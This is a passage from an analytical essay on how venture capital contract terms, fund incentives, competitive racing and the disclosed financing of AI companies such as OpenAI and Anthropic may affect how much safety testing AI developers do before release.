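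Investors could end the pressure by handing over several years' money at once, but they would lose their chance to stop a failing project. Roth (2018), in *Flexibility Versus Agency*, models this tradeoff. A founder needs *k* now and *K* in total, and may raise a larger first sum, *k*<sub>1</sub>, which saves an amount *f* because suppliers and employees trust a well-funded company. News about the project then arrives. The founder either raises the rest and finishes, or wastes the leftover cash on things that are pleasant but useless. The founder wastes it if:

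(1 − γ) × (R + k<sub>1</sub> + f − K) < θ × (k<sub>1</sub> − k)

Here *γ* is the first investor's share of the company, *R* is the payoff now expected from the finished project, and *θ* is what a wasted dollar is worth to the founder.

Suppose a project needs $20 million now and $100 million in total. The founder raises $60 million at the start, which lowers the total cost by $5 million, and gives up half the company. Bad news then reduces the expected payoff to $60 million. Finishing would cost another $75 million, so the project should stop. But the company has $40 million in hand and needs only $35 million more from new investors, who can still get their money back. The founder continues because finishing brings him or her $12.5 million, while wasting the cash brings $10 million if *θ* is one quarter. If the founder had raised only $20 million at the start, no one would have supplied the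 remaining $80 million, and the project would have ended after the bad news.

Roth concludes that investors should provide most of their money upfront when early news reveals little, and later when it reveals a lot. A public launch reveals a lot about demand, so an investor may well want to see one before investing more. Private safety tests may reveal very little about demand, and four months of them could even look to an investor like the idle spending that staged financing is meant to prevent.

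A shorter runway can, however, improve early preparation. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, model an entrepreneur who must reach a milestone by a fixed date. The entrepreneur can pursue an initial idea, which is quick but may be fundamentally flawed, or look for a better one. An optimistic entrepreneur with plenty of time tries the initial idea, gives up on it, looks for alternatives, and returns to it once too little time remains to use anything new. The same entrepreneur, given less time at the outset, may look for alternatives first, while there is still time to use one. A founder in this position is most likely to rush at the end of the runway.

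In this model, preparation raises the chance of reaching the milestone, but safety work that protects only outsiders does not. Ample cash removes one reason to cut tests short, but an entrepreneur who cared only about the milestone would still skip that safety work, however much time there was.

Struggling startups also do not always gain by gambling. *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (Wang, 2026) models a startup whose value fluctuates until it reaches either a funding target or the point of failure. If the target and the failure point are far apart, the best strategy is riskiest near failure and becomes safer as the company improves. If they are close together, the pattern reverses.

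### Why funds want very large successes

Investors, like founders, can gain from a gamble. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (2015), by Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives figures from Horsley Bridge, which has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the funds' investments produced about 60% of their returns. *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2020) cites data from the investor Correlation Ventures, in which 65% of investments returned less than they cost and only 4% returned more than ten times their cost.

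If a fund makes twenty equal bets, and nineteen fail completely while one returns 60 times its cost, the fund triples its money. If the one success returns 20 times its cost, the fund only breaks even. If all twenty companies play it safe and double in value, the fund doubles its money, which is less than it makes from nineteen failures and one 60-fold return. Dixon also found that the best funds lost money on their investments more often than good funds did.

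This does not prove that pushing companies to take risks improves a fund's returns, because the best funds may have chosen companies with more extreme prospects. CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, calculates that making fifty-fold winners 10% more common would raise a fund's multiple only from about 2.6 to 2.65. Paying lower prices or avoiding losses would help more. But in that calculation, fifty-fold winners produce only about a fifth of the fund's returns. In Dixon's data, having 10% more of the investments that produced 60% of returns would raise returns by about 6%.

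### Carried interest and the return target

The manager of a $100 million fund who earns 20% of its profits receives:

carried interest = 20% × (final value − $100 million), or nothing if the fund makes a loss

Carried interest has the payoff of a call option, the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. If the fund is certain to end at $100 million, the manager earns no carried interest. A gamble with a 40% chance of $200 million and a 60% chance of nothing lowers the fund's average value to $80 million but pays the manager $8 million on average. Broughman and Wansley count carried interest as another reason for venture firms to encourage risky strategies.

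The incentive is strongest when a fund is near or below break-even. Well above that point, taking more risk may not raise the manager's average pay. A manager whose fund is certain to end at $300 million earns $40 million, and would earn the same on average from an even chance of $200 million or $400 million. A manager who hopes to raise another fund also has reason to avoid a conspicuous loss.

The return target is a separate matter. Suppose a fund has bought shares in a company at a valuation of $7.5 billion, and the company must now choose between two plans. One has a 30% chance of ending in a $20 billion sale, and the other has a 6% chance of a $90 billion sale. Otherwise the company is worth nothing. The likelier sale is worth $6 billion on average and the long shot $5.4 billion. But even without further dilution, a $20 billion sale returns only 2.7 times the entry price, while a $90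 billion sale returns twelve times. Only the long shot can meet a target of ten times. (Neither plan would justify paying $7.5 billion in the first place, so the example suits a company whose prospects have worsened since the fund invested.)

A fund manager who rejects any plan that cannot reach the target return will choose a less valuable plan whenever the more valuable one falls short. Using the target as a rule of thumb for picking companies need not distort decisions. If one investment in ten succeeds, each success has to return ten times its cost for the fund to break even. But a plan with a 30% chance of success needs to return only 3.3 times its cost to break even, so the target adds no information once the manager has estimated a particular plan's odds.

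Carried interest can lead a fund manager to prefer the larger, less likely sale even without a hurdle. Suppose the $100 million fund paid $30 million for its shares in this company, and its other investments will return $40 million. The $20 billion sale would bring the fund's total return to $120 million and pay the manager $4 million, or $1.2 million on average at a 30% chance. The $90 billion sale would bring the total to $400 million and pay the manager $60 million, or $3.6 million on average at a 6% chance. The manager therefore earns three times as much on average from the plan that is worse for the fund's investors. If the other investments returned $300 million instead, the manager would narrowly prefer the likelier sale.

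Even then, the plan that is riskier for investors may be safer for the public, as in Kestrel's earlier choice between a quick launch and further testing.

### Rivalry without investors

Competition could shorten safety work even if no company had any investors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

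Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take full precautions. If two teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

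*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers who take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human experts. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. Most of the extra risk comes from the contest for commercial leadership. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed. No one in the model sells shares or runs out of cash, so rivalry alone is enough to produce risky releases, though finance could add to the danger by paying for more teams.

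Rivals do not always race, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two profit-seeking companies can restrain each other when the risk of disaster is high enough, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. They have no such reason for restraint when the harm falls only on outsiders. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, since a company can build a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, ignorance of a rival's progress is usually safer.

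*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that rivalry encourages unsafe development. In the experiment, 338 participants played a game in pairs, each repeatedly choosing safe or unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was weaker. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the researchers' planned hypotheses had failed, and the players risked only their own winnings.

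Interviews with people in the industry do not easily separate the two explanations. In ten of the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers gave financial pressure as a reason companies would release models that can automate AI research. But financial pressure here covers both investors' money and revenue from customers, and a company can lose either to a rival.

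A better test would compare companies that face the same competitors but have different amounts of cash. If only rivalry matters, a competitor's launch should shorten testing as much at a company with three years of cash as at one with three months. If finance matters too, the company with three months of cash should shorten its testing more, and should also test less as a funding round approaches, even when no competitor has launched anything.

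Companies do not run short of cash at random, however. A weak product may cause a company both to run short and to fall behind its rivals. The cleanest evidence would come from a funding shock unrelated to the product, such as the collapse of a fund that was about to invest. If the company that lost the money then launched with less testing than rivals that had already received theirs, competition alone could not explain the difference.

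## Statistical studies and surveys of venture-backed companies

Investors pick companies they expect to do well, so venture-backed companies would differ from others even if the investors' money and advice changed nothing. Broughman and Wansley note that venture-backed startups make up less than a quarter of 1% of new American businesses, but accounted for 47% of stock market listings from 1995 to 2018. Nobody can tell from those figures how much of that success the investors caused. The same problem affects almost every statistic on how venture capital changes a company's behavior.

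### Speed to market

The finding that comes closest to showing hurried releases is more than 25 years old. *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy* (Hellmann and Puri, 2000) used a hand-collected database of Silicon Valley technology startups and found that venture-backed companies brought their products to market significantly sooner than the others. The difference was larger for "innovators", which were introducing something new, than for "imitators", which were following other companies. Innovators were also more likely to get venture capital in the first place.

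Suppose that 50 of 100 startups will need six months to launch and the other 50 will need 18, whether or not investors back them. Investors prefer companies that are nearly ready, so they back 40 of the quick ones and 10 of the slow ones. The backed companies take 8.4 months on average and the rest take 15.6. Venture capital saves no time in this example, but a researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that it saves about seven months. Economists call this selection, and they use the term "treatment effect" for a change that investors cause. The association that Hellmann and Puri found could be partly selection and partly a treatment effect.

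Even if venture funding itself makes companies launch sooner, it may not make their releases riskier. If Kestrel uses its investors' money to hire twice as many testers, it may finish four months of safety tests in two. If its investors instead press it to drop half the tests, it also launches two months early, but the release is riskier. A study that records only launch dates cannot distinguish these two cases.

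*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) used new airline routes to isolate investors' influence. The routes shortened the journey between venture investors and companies already in their portfolios, and those companies then became more innovative and more likely to go public or be acquired. The investors had chosen the companies before the routes opened, so selection is unlikely to explain the results. But the routes changed how closely investors were involved, not the financing terms, and the study did not look at product testing.

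### Patience with struggling companies

In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) measured venture investors' tolerance for failure by their willingness to keep investing in underperforming companies. Among venture-backed companies that had gone public, those with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, and tolerance mattered most where the risk of failure was high. Tian and Wang also present evidence that the result does not come from tolerant investors and innovative startups seeking each other out.

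Investors' tolerance for failure could raise or lower the risk to the public. A founder who expects support after a failure is freer to try a more dangerous idea, but also freer to postpone a launch when a test goes badly. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's terms, a tolerant investor lowers financing risk, which weakens one of the reasons to launch early.

The sample leaves out every company that never went public. If tolerant investors also keep reckless companies alive longer, most of those companies would be missing from the data.

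### What riskier funds earn

The results in Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity*, at first seem to support the idea that venture funds seek risk. For 1,040 venture funds with at least four years of quarterly returns, they estimated how much of the variation in each fund's returns came from the stock market. The rest is the fund's own, or idiosyncratic, risk. The 25% of funds with the most idiosyncratic risk beat the market benchmark by 2.55% a quarter, or about 10.6% a year. The 25% with the least fell short by 1.6% a quarter, or about 6.2% a year. The gap remained when they compared funds of similar size, funds that started in the same period and funds that invest at the same stage.

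Their explanation, however, is almost the reverse of Broughman and Wansley's. In their model, fund managers dislike risk because much of their own wealth depends on a few companies. The managers settle their pay with the pension funds and endowments before they know which startups they will find. They will then invest in an unusually risky startup only at a lower price per share. The pension funds and endowments get the same low price, so they earn more on average. Under this model, the founder of a riskier startup has to give up more of the company for the same money.

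The correlation between profit and volatility may also simply reflect a few very large winners. A fund that owns one startup whose value jumps tenfold will look both profitable and volatile, while a fund whose companies slowly lose value will look unprofitable and stable. This would tend to produce the correlation even if every manager had taken the same risks, and sorting the funds by size or age does not obviously remove it.

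Ewens and colleagues also address the worry about carried interest. They show that a risk-averse manager who shared in losses as well as gains would diversify too much, while one who was paid only on returns above a high hurdle would gamble. The standard contract pays the manager a share of any profit, which they argue leaves little reason to change the fund's risk in either direction. They assume that the manager expects the fund to do well, so their argument does not cover the earlier example of a manager whose fund is close to break-even.

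### Dilution and debt

*The Leveraging of Silicon Valley* (Davis, Morse and Wang, 2018) models a founder who values both their stake and keeping the company alive. Selling more of the company reduces what the founder gains from a successful gamble but not the pleasure of staying in business, so too much dilution leads the founder to choose the safer and less valuable strategy. In Broughman and Wansley's example, the size of the founder's stake made no difference to the choice when everyone held common stock. The results differ because the founder in Davis and colleagues' model values staying in business for its own sake.

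In this model, investors can restore the founder's appetite for risk with venture debt, a loan to a startup that already has venture investors. Borrowers typically have two to three years to repay, at 10–15% interest, and lenders expect to be repaid from the next sale of shares. The loan lets the startup delay that sale until it has reached a milestone and can get a better price. Evalve, a maker of heart-valve devices, borrowed $4 million shortly after its $12 million Series B. Its chief executive, Ferolyn Powell, said the extra time to hit a critical milestone paid for itself by raising the valuation and avoiding dilution.

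Davis and colleagues looked for these effects in Crunchbase data on 62,403 technology startups and 135,069 financing rounds from 2000 to 2017. At the seed and Series A stage, startups facing one standard deviation more dilution were seven percentage points more likely to borrow. Early-stage borrowers went back to investors 82 days sooner than startups that sold shares, after adjustment for the amount raised. A loan may therefore give a startup more time for testing, though apparently not much more.

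The evidence on risk-taking is much weaker. In the 2018 draft, startups that borrowed at the seed or Series A stage had a 10.9% higher risk of closing in any given year than those that sold shares. In the 2020 version of the same study, Davis and colleagues report that venture debt lowers the risk of closure by 1.6–4.4% and raises the rate of successful exits by 4.3–5.3%. The 2018 draft acknowledges that its comparison may not have removed all selection effects. It also counts a company as inactive if Crunchbase has recorded no news of it for two years, which could include a startup that is still developing a product without publicity.

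Davis and colleagues present the first result as a sign that debt makes founders bolder, and the second, opposite result as a sign that a longer runway can prevent closures. If the theory fits both, closures are a poor test of whether founders took more risk. Neither version has data on the strategy a founder chose.

### Contract terms and company value

Better evidence would come from comparing the same startup and investor under different contracts. Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2018), in *Venture Capital Contracts*, try to approximate this with data on more than 10,000 first financing rounds. Simply comparing startups that signed different contracts would mislead, because a weak startup may have to accept harsh terms and would have done badly under any terms. The paper therefore models how founders and investors search for each other. Each side can sign with the partner it has met or wait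 for a better one, so the deals they accept are evidence of how good they think their alternatives are. The paper then uses this model to estimate what a given pair would have achieved under another contract.

In an earlier version of their paper, Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg find that in almost all deals, investors take a larger share of the equity than would be best for the company. Participation rights and investor board seats both reduce the company's value while shifting more of it to the investors. In the published version (2021), they again conclude that investors get more investor-friendly terms than would maximize the startup's value. They add that good investors still leave startups better off because of what else they contribute, and they call selection a first-order factor in any study of contracts.

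This seems to conflict with Broughman and Wansley's worked example, in which participating preferred stock made the company more valuable by persuading the founder to take the risky strategy. If participation rights lower value in practice, founders may not respond that way, may take bad risks, or may work less hard because they own less of the result. The estimates can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Only the bad risks would much worry the public, and even those might be purely financial.

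The finding also concerns participation rights, a contract term that has nearly disappeared. Bengtsson and Sensoy (2009), in *Changing the Nexus*, found them in 71% of 227 contracts, most of which were from 2006 and 2007. In Cooley's 2026 count, about 2% of deals had them. The differences between the samples are too small to explain the drop.

Bengtsson and Sensoy mainly studied how contract terms change from one financing round to the next, using contracts from 210 companies with an average of 14 months between rounds. More than half of the new contracts matched the previous one on all six financial terms they examined, even though many of the companies had launched products, changed managers or merged in the meantime. When terms changed in the investors' favor, it was often because the valuation had not risen or new investors were joining.

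New investors in a struggling company have good reason to ask for more protection. Suppose Kestrel, with $61 million of existing preferences, raises another $10 million and is later sold for $40 million. The new investor gets back only $5.6 million if all preferences rank equally, but the full $10 million if the new preference ranks first. Earlier investors may also have to make concessions. They lost shares or preferred rights in major renegotiations in 6% of cases, and the old contracts changed in smaller ways in about half.

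This timing makes it hard to study how financing terms affect releases. If a study found that AI startups with harsh terms tested their models less, the terms might still have had no effect. A bad year could explain both facts, since it would make new investors demand protection and make founders desperate to launch.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments can avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides who gets which contract. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining* (Kagan, Hyndman and Qi, 2026), participants played entrepreneurs and investors who negotiated over shares in a startup. Some investors would hold common stock, and others would hold preferred stock with a liquidation preference.

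Bargaining theory predicts that investors with this protection will settle for a smaller share of the company. In the experiments, they did so when the entrepreneur could still launch a smaller business without them. When the entrepreneur had no alternative, the investors' shares fell too little to make up for the entrepreneur's extra risk. The founder in Broughman and Wansley's account accepted preferred stock because investors paid a much higher price for it. The experiments suggest that founders with no alternative may take on the risk without getting a high enough price to make up for it.

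Entrepreneurs who reached a full agreement kept about eight percentage points more of the company when they faced one investor than when they faced two, although they were more likely to get at least some money with two. Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg similarly estimate that making it easier for founders and investors to find each other shifts bargaining power to the investors. A founder who wants time for safety tests probably cannot count on competition among investors to provide it.

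The experiments ended once the participants had divided the shares, and nobody went on to run a company. The results therefore show who bears the risk under each contract, but not whether bearing that risk changes what a founder does.

### How far headline valuations mislead

If founders rush launches to secure a higher valuation, they may be pursuing a figure that overstates what their company is worth. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) examined 135 American companies with post-money valuations above $1 billion. They used the companies' legal filings to estimate the value of each class of share, given its rights. The headline valuations were on average 48% above the estimated fair value, and 14 were more than twice as high. By these estimates, 65 of the companies, nearly half, were worth less than $1 billion. The estimates come from an option-pricing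 model, which requires assumptions about how volatile the companies' values are and how long the companies will take to go public or be sold.

Kestrel's $250 million valuation illustrates where the gap comes from. Suppose the company has even odds of selling for $50 million or $295 million, and all its preferences rank equally.

| Value per share | Sale at $50 million | Sale at $295 million | Average |
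|---|---|---|---|
| Series B preferred | $16.39 | $23.61 | $20.00 |
| Series A preferred | $4.10 | $23.61 | $13.85 |
| Founders' common | $0 | $23.61 | $11.80 |

The Series B investors paid a fair price of $20 a share. But Kestrel is worth only $172.5 million on average, so its headline valuation is about 45% too high. If the Series B preference ranked ahead of the others, those investors would recover their full $50 million in the bad sale. A price of $20 a share would then be fair even if the good sale brought in only $250 million, and Kestrel would be worth $150 million on average.

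A founder who badly needs a higher headline valuation can therefore get one by offering new investors better protection, without launching anything. This weakens the link between valuation step-ups and hurried releases. But a larger liquidation preference can give founders more reason to gamble later if the company struggles.

Davis and colleagues treat a small rise in valuation as a sign that a startup has missed its targets. This measure may miss some of those startups, because they could have kept their valuations up by giving investors better terms, as the pattern in Bengtsson and Sensoy's contracts suggests.

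### Open-source work before a funding round

Some evidence suggests that startups do more work in public when they are about to raise money. Conti, Peukert and Roche (2021), in *Beefing IT up for your investor?*, linked records on about 160,000 American startups to their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Startups became more active in the year before their first financing round and less active in the year after it.

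Conti and colleagues compared each startup with itself at other times, which rules out the explanation that funded startups were always better at programming. The timing could still be a coincidence, because a startup may write a lot of code and look for investors when its product is nearly finished. The drop in coding after the funding round is harder to explain that way, and fits the idea that founders were working partly to impress investors.

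If AI startups behave similarly, some may publish model weights to get investors' attention. No comparable study of model weights seems to exist, however, and publishing weights carries different risks from activity on GitHub. Most GitHub activity is ordinary software work, and much of it uses or improves other people's code. A startup loses little by reducing that activity after a funding round, but it cannot take back model weights it has published.

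### Harm to outsiders

None of these studies measures external harm. There appears to be no statistical work comparing venture-backed companies with similar companies on product recalls, data breaches, regulatory violations or the disclosure of safety problems. No one seems to have tested whether such harm becomes more common as a company runs low on cash or approaches a funding round.

The argument for a link therefore rests on individual cases. Broughman and Wansley name Uber, WeWork and FTX as companies whose investors were unable or unwilling to stop founders from misbehaving. Scholars picked these examples after the companies' scandals were already known. The cases show that venture investors sometimes fail to prevent harm, but not that venture-backed companies cause more harm than other companies.

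A researcher could match regulators' records of recalls and breaches to a funding database, but well-funded companies attract attention. Suppose venture-backed companies and a comparison group each have 20 data breaches, and outsiders discover 15 in the first group and five in the second. Venture capital would then appear to triple the number of breaches, even though both groups had the same number.

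There is also little evidence on whether investors look for such risks before they invest. Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) examined the 50 largest venture capital firms and three startup accelerators, and concluded that almost all lacked adequate checks on human-rights risks. This finding is better evidence of firms' policies than of what happens in a particular deal, because a firm with no formal procedure may still ask a founder hard questions about safety.

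Venture lenders seem to look mainly at whether a company will raise its next round. Davis and colleagues quote a lawyer who said that lenders to very young companies study the venture investors' record and the likelihood of a Series B. Silicon Valley Bank's internal slides likewise listed future equity funding as the main source of repayment. A lender with these priorities would care about a dangerous product if the danger might deter the next investor.

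### Applying the findings to AI releases

Many of the companies in these studies have milestones they cannot easily rush. Gonzalez-Uribe and Mann (2024) find that when a patent grant or the end of a clinical trial leads to a new funding round or an acquisition, the startup essentially always pays off its venture loan. A drug company cannot finish a trial by skipping the safety measurements, because those measurements are part of the trial. An AI startup's milestone may be a launch, whose date it sets itself. Pressure to reach the next round could therefore reduce safety work more at an AI startup than at a drug company with the same contract, in which case averages across industries would understate the effect at AI startups.

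Deal size also limits how widely the results apply. The average round in Bengtsson and Sensoy's sample was $12.5 million, at a post-money valuation of $67 million. Those figures are close to Kestrel's Series A, so the results may apply reasonably well to ordinary AI startups, at least where the contract terms are still in use. They are a poor guide to OpenAI, which raised nearly 10,000 times the average round in a single quarter of 2026.

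A study that directly measured harm from AI releases would need a very large sample. If 2% of releases caused serious harm when the developer had plenty of cash, and 3% did when it was running out, a researcher would need about 3,800 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study limited to the leading developers would have far fewer releases than that.

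The length of testing would be much easier to study. If developers test for 60 days on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and a shortage of cash cuts this by 15 days, a study could detect the difference with about 63 releases from developers short of cash and 63 from others. The researcher would still need separate evidence that the shorter testing made the product more dangerous. The study would also need the dates on which testing began and ended and the developer's cash balance at the time, which private companies have little reason to publish.

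## What the financing terms of AI companies reward

Investors who promise money in stages set conditions for each later payment. In the AI contracts that companies have disclosed or journalists have described, those conditions concerned revenue, legal form, computing capacity, a further funding round or a stock market listing, rather than a launch date or a passed safety test.

| Financing | What releases or converts the money | What reduces, delays or reverses it |
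|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 round, $6.6 billion | Paid at the start | No restructuring within two years |
| OpenAI, Thrive's option, up to $1 billion | A revenue target | Thrive may decline |
| OpenAI, round led by SoftBank, $40 billion | Paid in installments | No restructuring by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI, later part of Amazon's pledge, $35 billion | Reportedly a listing or a technical breakthrough | Conditions not met |
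| Anthropic, Google's facility, $20 billion | Revenue and conditions in computing contracts | Missed revenue targets |
| Anthropic, Amazon's facility, $15 billion | Computing capacity | Missed capacity milestones |
| Anthropic, Amazon's notes, $8 billion | Funding rounds | A cap on Amazon's stake |
| Anthropic, Broadcom's notes, $42 billion | Rent due on chips | Higher interest during a breach |
| Mistral, Microsoft's convertible, €15 million | The next funding round | Not disclosed |
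| Zhipu and MiniMax, shares sold before listing | Paid at the start | No listing by a deadline |

### Legal form and a listing

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and the company's structure capped what investors could earn. The new investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a similar condition on the $40 billion round it led in March 2025, which would have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

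OpenAI badly needed this money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarizes audited accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron, which show that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. The $20 billion that depended on SoftBank's condition nearly equaled that year's loss. This gave OpenAI a strong incentive to change its legal form, but a faster launch would not have met the condition. OpenAI also needed two state attorneys general not to object to the restructuring, which if anything gave it a reason to avoid a scandal that year.

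Amazon pledged $50 billion to OpenAI in 2026, of which $35 billion depended on later conditions. Press reports described these as a stock market listing or the achievement of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do most work as well as people. If those reports are right, the AGI condition is the only trigger in the table based on a technical achievement. It would reward OpenAI for building a more capable system, whether or not the public could use it.

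The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had given earlier investors redemption rights linked to listing deadlines. A redemption right lets an investor sell shares back to the company, usually at the original price plus interest. If an investor put in $100 million at 8% a year and the company missed a three-year deadline, the company would owe the investor about $126 million. Such a right is closer to a loan than anything in Kestrel's contracts, and a company that had already spent the money might be unable to pay. The deadline gives managers a reason to do whatever makes a listing possible. A popular new model might help, and so might a clean safety record, since a scandal could delay the listing.

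### Revenue

Thrive Capital, the venture firm that led OpenAI's October 2024 round, also got an option to invest up to $1 billion more at the same $157 billion valuation if OpenAI reached a revenue target. Much of the option's benefit goes to Thrive. The SoftBank round valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. Ignoring any shares issued in between, $1 billion invested at the older price would have bought shares worth about $1.66 billion, and the other shareholders would have borne the $660 million difference. Reaching the target therefore costs them money, much as conversion costs the founder in Cornelli and Yosha's model. That cost is very small compared with the $103 billion rise in valuation, so it is very unlikely to have discouraged anyone from pursuing revenue.

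Google's commitment to Anthropic is much larger. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google would pay $10 billion at once and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. Anthropic described the terms more fully in October, in the S-1 prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Access depends on conditions in certain computing contracts and on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. If revenue falls short, Google can defer the portion tied to revenue targets. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue, and it is unclear why the figures differ.

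A revenue target could encourage an early launch, because a model that customers cannot use earns nothing. For Anthropic, the effect is probably small in late 2026, because its twelve-month revenue is already growing by roughly $5 billion a month. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $5.7 billion a month. At the end of 2025 it was earning at an annual rate of about $9 billion, or $750 million a month. As 2026 ends, each new month adds about $5.7 billion to the twelve-month total and replaces a month worth about $750 million.

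Suppose Anthropic holds back a new model for three months to test it, loses $3 billion of sales and ends up $1 billion below Google's target. At that rate of growth, it would make up the shortfall in about a week. Anthropic had always exceeded the targets, according to its prospectus, and had drawn none of the money by the end of June. The delay would matter much more to a company whose revenue had stopped growing. It would also matter more if the targets rise steeply, which outsiders cannot check because Anthropic has blacked them out.

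Revenue targets reward quick hosted releases and discourage releasing open weights, which is harder to reverse. Anthropic, for example, gets paid when people use its Claude models on computers that it or its partners control. If it published the weights, customers could run Claude elsewhere without paying Anthropic.

### Computing capacity and fixed bills

Amazon agreed in April 2026 to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of further financing, in steps of $5 billion. According to Zinner, Amazon releases the money when Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, say Amazon releases the money when it delivers the capacity, and that the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares. On either account, the financing depends on computing capacity, so launching a model a month earlier would not bring it forward.

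Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent. According to Rijo's account of the contract, the notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if issued during a contractual "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years, and at 13% to about $1.90 billion. Deferring rent this way reduces Anthropic's need for cash now but increases it later.

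The largest financial pressure on Anthropic probably comes from its contracts to buy computing power from its investors. It has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts the total at $269.4 billion. Spread evenly, that is about $35 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less, and Zinner notes that it can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

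Fixed computing bills make it expensive to delay a model, but less so if the company can use the chips for other work. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool, so it can use capacity meant for a delayed model to run older models or train the next one. The delay then costs it the extra revenue the new model would have earned. Some of Anthropic's bills are also fixed only for a limited time. Its arrangements with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, but either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

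Anthropic is far from Kestrel's position of having six months' cash and a funding round still to negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. It could sustain losses of that size for decades, but not a long fall in revenue, because its purchase and lease commitments came to $895.4 billion in November. According to a summary in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), cancellation rights or unmet preconditions cover $213.8 billion of that. The remaining $681.6 billion is about five times Anthropic's cash.

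So Anthropic has little reason to rush any one launch to make payroll, and a strong reason to keep its models selling for years. A company in that position can spend a few months testing a model, but would find it much harder to withdraw its best-selling one, or to stop selling new models while its rivals continued to.

Anthropic's investors have mixed interests in how soon it releases models. Anthropic pays the big cloud companies fees on nearly half of its sales, according to Rijo, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft all lose income if a popular model is late. But all three also offer competing models, and customers might switch to those if a new Claude model is delayed.

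### Notes that convert at a funding round

Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Some of the notes converted into nonvoting preferred stock in early 2026, and The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* identifies Anthropic's latest funding round as the trigger. Another $6.2 billion in notes has not converted, because conversion would have raised Amazon's stake above the 12% its agreement allows. These notes pay no interest, and when they fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash or Amazon can deduct the sum from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial contracts.

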